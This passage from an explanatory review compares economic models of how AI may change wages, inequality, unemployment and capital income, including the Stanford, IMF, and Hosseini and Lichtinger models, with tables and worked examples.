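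For example, if the relative cost reduction is 10 percent, *σ* is 1.57 (the Stanford value) and mobility is 2, the occupation's wage falls by 1.5 percent relative to others when *a* is 2 and rises by 3 percent when *a* is 1. Raising mobility to 5 would halve the 1.5 percent fall, because people who leave the occupation push down wages elsewhere and ease the pressure on the wages of those who stay.

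Carpena and Galle applied this model to language models and found that total real income rises by 8.7 percent. About half of the increase comes from people finding jobs or working longer hours, which leaves a gain in hourly pay of roughly 4 percent. All occupations gain, but scientific technicians and administrative workers gain least.

Inequality between groups of workers falls slightly. High-school dropouts gain the most, 9.3 percent, according to *Will AI Make Workers Better Off?*, a summary by RFBerlin, the research institute that published the paper. The correlation between a group's starting income and its gain is −0.27, so starting income explains only about 7 percent of the variation in gains.

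Carpena and Galle reached the 8.7 percent by taking the productivity gains of management consultants in an experiment and applying them to other occupations, scaled by how exposed each one is to AI. RFBerlin acknowledges that these are "strong assumptions". The formula is more useful than the forecast because it shows why wages can move in opposite directions in two occupations with the same exposure to AI.

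### Two ways inequality could rise

All the models so far ignore differences between employers. *When AI Levels the Playing Field* (Chen and Meng, 2026) argues that AI could make workers more equal and still widen pay gaps, because some firms would benefit from it far more than others.

In their model, AI adds the same amount to everyone's output. If one worker produces 10 reports and another 20, and AI adds 10 to each, they produce 20 and 30. The stronger worker used to produce twice as much and now produces only 50 percent more. Skill therefore matters less, and a firm's success depends more on its data, computing power and organization. Firms with more of these make higher profits and share some of the profit with their staff.

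With Chen and Meng's values, a firm with twice the assets of a competitor makes about 25 percent more profit before AI and 64 percent more after it. The pay advantage of its staff grows from about 4 to 10 percent. These gaps widen only if AI relies more heavily on such assets than ordinary production does. If good AI is cheap and available to every firm, the gaps between firms shrink instead.

Chen and Meng's paper does not show whether inequality is more likely to rise or fall. In its main calculation, the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1, rises by 0.005, but Chen and Meng chose their parameters partly to produce that number. The coefficient falls instead if firms share less of their profits with workers, within the range that other studies have found. Chen and Meng describe their contribution as the mechanism, "not a verdict on the sign" of the change in inequality.

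The Stanford model does omit this mechanism, because it assumes that competition leaves no firm able to pay its staff a share of extra profits. Lazarevski criticized the same assumption, arguing that employers with more bargaining power could hold wages down. Chen and Meng argue that even generous employers could increase inequality if only some people work for them.

*Is AI Widening the Wage Gap?* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger rise in inequality, but from weaker evidence. The study simulated 1,000 Chinese workers over five years. Each year, a language model was given each worker's age, job and pay, and chose whether the worker would learn new skills, change occupation, stay put or stop working. The average wage of the top tenth rose from 5.3 to 7.7 times that of the bottom tenth.

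Fixed rules set the wages in this simulation. A worker who successfully learns new skills gets a 21 percent raise (a figure unrelated to the Stanford one), while one who stays in a highly exposed job takes a 25 percent cut. Someone who successfully learns new skills every year would earn 2.6 times as much after five years (1.21⁵ = 2.59). The simulation has no firms, so having many newly trained workers never lowers the raise for training.

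More than half of the increase also occurred without AI. In 30 repeated runs, the ratio rose from 5.3 to an average of 7.3 with AI and 6.4 without it. When workers chose at random, the ratio was 5.7 with AI and 5.8 without it. Hu and colleagues caution that their results are not a validated forecast of Chinese wages. The results show how unequal access to retraining could widen pay gaps, but provide very little evidence about whether it will.

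### How much weight do the models bear?

The table compares the models by the assumption that matters most for inequality. The measures differ, so only the first two numbers are roughly comparable.

| Model | Method | Most important assumption | Wage inequality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Althoff and Reichardt, June, moderate scenario | Estimated from careers and wages | AI lowers the skill that tasks require | 90–10 ratio falls by 24%, or 15% with adoption costs |
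| Hosseini and Lichtinger | Calibrated to wages and employment by occupation | AI saves the most time in well-paid work | 90–10 ratio between occupations rises by 9% |
| Freund and Mann | Estimated from careers and wages | AI takes over tasks that well-paid people are good at | Low earners gain at most about 4 points more than high earners |
| Carpena and Galle | Partly estimated, partly based on other studies | AI replaces people in some jobs more than in others | Falls slightly |
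| Autor and Thompson | Theory and historical data | Which tasks AI takes over | Either direction |
| Ide and Talamàs | Theory | Whether AI can work alone | Either direction |
| Chen and Meng | Theory with illustrative numbers | Whether AI's benefits go to a few firms | Either direction |
| Hu and colleagues | Simulation | Preset raises and pay cuts | Top-to-bottom ratio rises by 45% |

The two models estimated from careers deserve the most weight, because they are fitted to data on how people with different skills moved between jobs and what they earned. Both predict that AI reduces inequality. But they are not fully independent, because they estimate skills from the same survey of Americans who were teenagers or young adults in 1979. Both also rely on O*NET's task descriptions and on ratings of what AI can do that come largely from language models, as do Hosseini and Lichtinger. If language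 models misjudge which work AI makes easier, all three results could be wrong in similar ways.

Hosseini and Lichtinger's model is the strongest reason to doubt that inequality will fall. It starts from nearly the same idea as the Stanford paper and uses similar data, but it reaches the opposite conclusion. Although the Stanford model is more detailed, its finding on inequality is not yet established, because such a similar model reverses it.

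These models provide little independent support for an average wage gain of 21 or 28 percent. The average depends mostly on how much researchers assume AI raises productivity. In Freund and Mann's scenario, AI is only just productive enough for firms in every occupation to use it, so the savings are small. Average wages at each level of starting pay change by at most a few percent, although individual workers can gain or lose far more. Carpena and Galle find a gain in hourly pay of about 4 percent, and Acemoglu's estimate for productivity is smaller. Wages would also rise a lot in Hosseini and Lichtinger's model, but that follows from their assumption that AI saves enough time to raise output per hour by about 20 percent in the average occupation.

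### What decides the sign

Inequality is more likely to fall if less skilled people gain more from AI than more skilled people doing the same task. Most experiments with AI assistants found that they do, and this is the best-supported part of the Stanford argument. These experiments can't show whether inequality will fall overall, because Hosseini and Lichtinger's result depends on pay gaps between occupations, which experiments on a single task can't measure.

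Movement between occupations then determines how much of the gain in well-paid work reaches everyone else. In Hosseini and Lichtinger's calculations, the variance of log wages rises by 0.046 if the rest of the wage structure stays fixed, but by only 0.029 once people can move in response to changing wages. Althoff and Reichardt assume that every change of occupation is equally difficult, apart from any skills the worker lacks. But a nurse who wants to become a lawyer needs a law degree and a license, however much AI simplifies legal work. Such barriers would protect high wages and weaken the equalizing effect.

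The response of demand to lower prices may explain most of the disagreement between the Stanford model and Hosseini and Lichtinger's. Althoff and Reichardt set the elasticity between occupations at 1.57, and Hosseini and Lichtinger set it at 5. The difference has a large effect on wages:

| Change in one occupation | Effect on its wage if *σ* = 1.57 | Effect on its wage if *σ* = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
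| Workers become 10% more productive | +3.5% | +7.9% |
| 10% more people join | −5.9% | −1.9% |

With the higher value of *σ*, well-paid workers keep most of what AI adds to their productivity and lose little when others enter their occupation. Hosseini and Lichtinger's formula weights productivity relative to entry by *σ* − 1, which is 4 with their value and 0.57, about a seventh as much, with the Stanford one. In their results, productivity widens the gap between high and low log wages only about twice as much as easier entry narrows it. The Stanford value would therefore probably turn their rise in inequality into a fall, although the formula is only approximate for changes this large.

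Hosseini and Lichtinger distinguish more than 900 occupations, and a high elasticity is reasonable between similar ones, because buyers can easily replace one kind of engineer's work with another's. But their model applies the same elasticity to engineers and cleaners, whose work is much harder to exchange. They note that estimates for skilled and unskilled labor are typically between 1.4 and 2. A value in that range seems more realistic for the gap between high and low wages, which favors the Stanford result.

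Uneven adoption could still delay or reverse the fall in inequality. AI raises productivity in well-paid occupations when the people already in them use it, but it makes those occupations easier to enter only when outsiders use it too. American graduates are more than twice as likely as other workers to use AI at work, so the productivity gains will probably come first. Hosseini and Lichtinger do not model adoption, and Freund and Mann assume that firms automate the same share of a given task in every occupation. Althoff and Reichardt include adoption costs and still find that inequality falls, but they compare economies that have had decades to adjust. Inequality could rise for years before then, while the people who would benefit most from simplification are still the least likely to use AI.

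## What about lost jobs and income from capital?

The results so far cover only wages, and in the model everyone aged 25 to 64 works. Althoff and Reichardt list unemployment, income from capital and new tasks among the things their paper leaves out. Unemployment would probably make the outcome worse for the lowest paid, at least for some years. Income from capital could make incomes less equal even if wages become more equal.

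### A labor market without unemployment

Everyone in the model always works, so total employment cannot fall. If AI takes over most of an occupation's tasks, the people who leave start another job the same year, no matter how many leave, and the switching penalty is their only loss from the move itself.

Even a short spell of unemployment would matter a lot on the paper's own measure of welfare. Take a worker whose gain from AI is equivalent to a permanent raise of 15 percent, the bottom of the range for current workers. Spending the first year on half pay would cancel the whole gain, even with 40 years of work ahead of her. For a worker at the top of the range, with a gain of 45 percent, it would take about three years on half pay. These periods are short partly because people in the model care so little about the distant future, with each year counting for only 78 percent as much as the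 one before. If each year counted for 96 percent as much, it would take more than four years on half pay to cancel the 15 percent gain.

How much unemployment AI causes depends on demand and speed. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labor market in which AI systems apply for the same openings as people and win them because they don't need time to search. This adds 7.2 percentage points to unemployment if buyers respond little to lower prices, and almost nothing if they respond strongly. Most dismissed workers find work again.

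In *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) model how the speed of AI improvement affects paid hours. AI immediately reduces the labor needed for each product, but firms take time to expand and sell more. In the model, a sudden improvement in AI cuts paid hours by 4.6 percent. The same improvement spread over seven years cuts them by only about a quarter of a percent, and they recover after about seven years. Althoff and Reichardt's welfare estimates for current workers assume that AI arrives all at once, which is when leaving out unemployment matters most.

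The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62.6 percent in 2025 to 57.0 percent in 2050 with moderate AI progress, according to InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it*. With rapid progress, they expected 55.0 percent, and unemployment of 6 percent instead of 4 (Wladawsky-Berger, 2026).

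A fall in participation from 62.6 to 57.0 percent means 9 percent fewer workers per adult. If AI caused all of it, the 28 percent rise in average wages would become a 16 percent rise in wages per adult (1.276 × 0.91 = 1.16). The 0.3 percent rise with adoption costs would become a fall of about 9 percent. AI would probably cause only part of the fall in participation, because an aging population would reduce it anyway. Some people would also work less by choice. Esposito and Zhang assume that people who can afford to consume 1 percent more want to work about 0.3 percent fewer hours at the same wage.

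### What job loss could do to the lowest paid

On the rough estimate used earlier, AI raises the wage at the 10th percentile by 52 percent without adoption costs and by 12 percent with them. Being out of work for an extra 11 percent of the time would cancel the 12 percent raise, while cancelling the 52 percent raise would take an extra 34 percent. The gains for the lowest paid are therefore fairly safe from job loss if adoption costs are low, but a much smaller loss of work could erase them if those costs are high.

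Wage statistics could hide such losses because they only cover people with jobs. Suppose five workers earn $10, $15, $20, $30 and $40 an hour, and the one earning $10 loses his job. The average wage rises from $23 to $26.25 even though nobody has had a raise, and the highest wage falls from 4 times the lowest to 2.7 times.

Job loss could also hold down pay for people who keep low-paid jobs. In the model, cleaners earn more partly because some leave for occupations that AI has made easier. If employers were slow to hire cleaners as technicians while laid-off clerks applied for cleaning work, cleaners' pay could fall during the transition.

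Many of the workers most exposed to AI are in a fairly good position to change jobs. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, counted 37.1 million Americans in the most exposed quarter of the workforce. Of these, 26.5 million are in occupations where workers have an above-average capacity to adapt, a measure that covers savings, age, local labor market density and how well skills transfer to other work (Brookings, *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*). The other 10.6 million would find it harder to adapt. The Stanford model can't distinguish the two groups this way, because its workers have no savings and all face the same switching cost.

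### Narrower wages, wider incomes

Well-paid people tend to own more shares and property, so income inequality can rise even when wage inequality falls. For example, a consultant might earn $100,000 in wages and $50,000 from investments, while a cleaner earns $30,000 in wages and has no investments. If AI raised the consultant's wage to $105,000, her investment income to $90,000 and the cleaner's wage to $36,000, the ratio of her wage to his would fall from 3.3 to 2.9, but the ratio of their total incomes would rise from 5 to 5.4.

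Althoff and Reichardt study only wages. In the earlier example of a partly automated occupation, about 20 percent of the revenue pays for AI. If that share were typical, then for every $100 workers earned before AI, they would earn $128 with it, and another $32 would be spent on AI. Some of the $32 would cover electricity, chips and staff, and the rest would be income for the AI's owners.

Wealth is much more concentrated than income. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) gives a US Gini coefficient of 0.75 for wealth and 0.42 for income before redistribution, and predicts that ownership of AI will be even more concentrated. In Karger and colleagues' survey, economists expected the richest tenth's share of wealth to rise from 71 percent in 2025 to 80 percent in 2050 if AI progress is rapid.

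Automation can also raise the return on all wealth, as Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022), in *Uneven Growth*, argue. It increases the demand for capital, and people supply more capital only if it earns a higher return. Rich households then build up their fortunes faster. In the simplest version of the theory, the return exceeds the rate at which people discount the future by

*q* · *s* · *a*

where *q* is the yearly chance that a household loses its fortune, *s* measures how strongly people prefer steady spending, and *a* is the share of income, after depreciation, that goes to capital. If *q* is 4.5 percent and *s* is 2, a rise in *a* from 20 to 25 percent widens the gap from 1.8 to 2.25 percentage points. Moll and colleagues estimate that the return to wealth has risen by 0.5 to 2 points since 1980. In their model, the automation of routine jobs explains about three-quarters of the increase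 in inequality among top incomes.

The same mechanism would reduce the wage gains in the Stanford model, which assumes a fixed 27 percent saving from automation regardless of how much firms use AI. If heavy demand let owners of chips and data centers charge more and earn a higher return, the saving would shrink, and so would workers' wage gains from automation.

### The IMF model

*AI Adoption and Inequality* (Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli, 2025), an International Monetary Fund working paper, adapts Moll and colleagues' model to AI in the United Kingdom, using a survey of 28,588 workers that records both pay and wealth. About 60 percent of workers at the 90th percentile of income are in occupations highly exposed to AI, compared with 15 percent at the 10th. AI therefore replaces more of well-paid people's work and holds down their wages. But these people also own the most wealth and keep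 more of it in assets such as shares, so they gain when returns rise.

In the table, changes in the Gini coefficients are in points on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Scenario | Wage inequality | Wealth inequality | Output | Average wage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier automation, 1980–2014 | +2.05 | +6.89 | +9.6% | +0.2% |
| AI replaces work | −1.73 | +7.18 | +10.6% | +0.2% |
| AI also makes some workers more valuable | −0.22 | +7.16 | +10.6% | +0.2% |
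| AI replaces work, and firms choose how much to adopt | −3.91 | +13.67 | +20.7% | −0.5% |

Wage inequality barely falls in the third row because the workers whom AI makes more valuable are mostly well paid. In the last row, firms adopt more AI because replacing expensive workers saves them more money. This lowers high wages further but also raises the return on capital, so wealth inequality rises by almost twice as much. When AI only replaces work, the best-paid workers' total income still rises because they gain more from their investments than they lose in wages.

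Wage inequality falls in both the IMF and Stanford models, but for different reasons. The IMF model doesn't include simplification. Its workers can't change occupation, so the people whose tasks AI takes over bear the whole loss. In the Stanford model, workers can change occupation, and automation has little effect on inequality. Neither model includes unemployment.

The direction of the IMF results is more informative than their size. In the first two AI scenarios, Rockall and colleagues assumed that AI would raise capital's share of income by 5.5 percentage points, as much as earlier automation did. They also left out most of the time savings behind the Stanford figure, which is partly why they found such a tiny change in average wages.

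Taxing capital is an obvious response to rising wealth inequality. In this model, a 15 percent tax lowers the wealth Gini by 3.7 points and the wage Gini by 3.4, but it also reduces output by 26.9 percent and average wages by 11.8 percent. The lost output is more than AI adds, so much of the loss must come from discouraging investment in general, not only in AI.

### Large AI companies and small businesses

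Althoff and Reichardt point out that AI could raise or lower inequality through its effect on business owners' incomes. Using AI requires little upfront investment, so it could help small firms compete with large ones and reduce inequality. But developing AI requires a lot of investment, which could concentrate profits in a few companies. The paper doesn't estimate either effect, so the net result is unknown.

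It also matters who can buy shares in those companies. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell argues that returns from AI startups increasingly go to private investors, while ordinary savers can't invest directly. Savers could do so if the companies sold shares to the public, but households without savings would still miss out. Trammell is more concerned about an economy in which machines do all the work. He thinks only a global, highly progressive tax on capital could prevent extreme inequality in that case. Such an economy would be far more automated than even the Stanford paper's rapid scenario, in which AI automates 37 percent of tasks.

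### When workers compete with AI on price

In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, Jackson and Kanik (2026) show how wages can fall for a large group while the economy grows. Firms in their model can use either AI or a replaceable worker for the same task, so the worker can't earn more than the AI costs. As AI improves, its price falls, and the worker's wage falls with it. People who build AI gain because both AI companies and the rest of the economy compete to hire them.

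The table applies the paper's equations to one of its illustrative cases, in which three groups of equal size start with equal pay. Total output rises by 10 percent.

| Group | Examples | Wage change by the end of the transition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Workers AI can replace | Customer service, routine coding | −45% |
| Workers who build AI | Machine learning engineers | +65% |
| Everyone else | Doctors, teachers | +10% |

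After the transition, all three wages rise with output. But if replaceable workers have no part in building AI, the transition never ends and their wages keep falling.

Retraining does not narrow this gap. If more of the replaceable workers retrain as AI builders, builders' pay falls, but AI also becomes cheaper to produce, which lowers the pay of those who don't retrain. The people who retrain still gain. In the Stanford model, by contrast, one of the main reasons wage gaps narrow is that workers move into better-paid work.

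Jackson and Kanik group workers by role rather than pay, so their result doesn't necessarily mean more inequality between high and low earners. They note that skilled workers would count as replaceable if AI lets others do their tasks. If most replaceable workers are well paid, their losses could reduce overall wage inequality.

They also consider several policies:

- A tax on AI builders could keep replaceable workers at their old pay. The tax rate rises at first and later falls, as the economy grows and a smaller share of the builders' pay covers the loss.
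- Sharing the gains in a fixed proportion requires a tax rate that keeps rising as AI improves.
- If one company controls AI, it charges more and slows adoption. Replaceable workers' wages fall less, but the economy produces less. A price cap or a full tax on the company's profits restores the competitive outcome.
- A tax on the monopoly's profits can't compensate replaceable workers by itself early on, because the profits are still too small.

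Taxes on pay do no damage in this model because everyone works the same amount whatever they earn. This makes compensating people who lose out look easier than it would be in practice.

### New tasks, new jobs and what students choose

New tasks would probably raise average wages and employment by creating more work for people. Esposito and Zhang cite research by David Autor and colleagues showing that about 60 percent of Americans in 2018, and 74 percent of professionals, worked under job titles that did not exist in 1940. If AI also creates mostly professional work, inequality would fall less, but nobody knows yet what skills the new tasks will require.

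New work may also come too late for many people who lose their jobs. Esposito and Zhang compared US industries by their exposure to automation during the spread of computers. By 1982, compared with an average industry, one with exposure a standard deviation higher had lost about 5 percent of its 1978 employment at older firms and gained less than 1 percent at newer ones. By 1998 the newer firms seemed to have made up more of the loss, but the estimates are too imprecise to be sure.

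Employers could also change how they divide work into jobs. Althoff and Reichardt keep each occupation's list of tasks fixed, apart from those that AI takes over. A hospital might instead give assistants the tasks that AI has simplified and leave the hardest ones to doctors. This would probably raise output, since people would spend more time on what they do best. The effect on inequality is unknown, because assistants would get work that used to be closed to them, but doctors who did only the hardest tasks might earn even more.

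Students in the model start work with the same mix of skills whether or not AI exists. In reality, fewer students would probably train for jobs where AI lowers pay. The skills for those jobs would become scarcer and their pay would recover somewhat, so inequality would fall by less than the model predicts. Average wages could end up higher or lower than predicted, because students would move toward more valuable skills but might also spend less time in education.

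AI developers may also respond to wages. Althoff and Reichardt take AI's abilities as given, but companies would gain the most from simplifying work that requires scarce, expensive skills. If they concentrate on that work, wage inequality would probably fall further, but more of the savings could go to the companies' owners.
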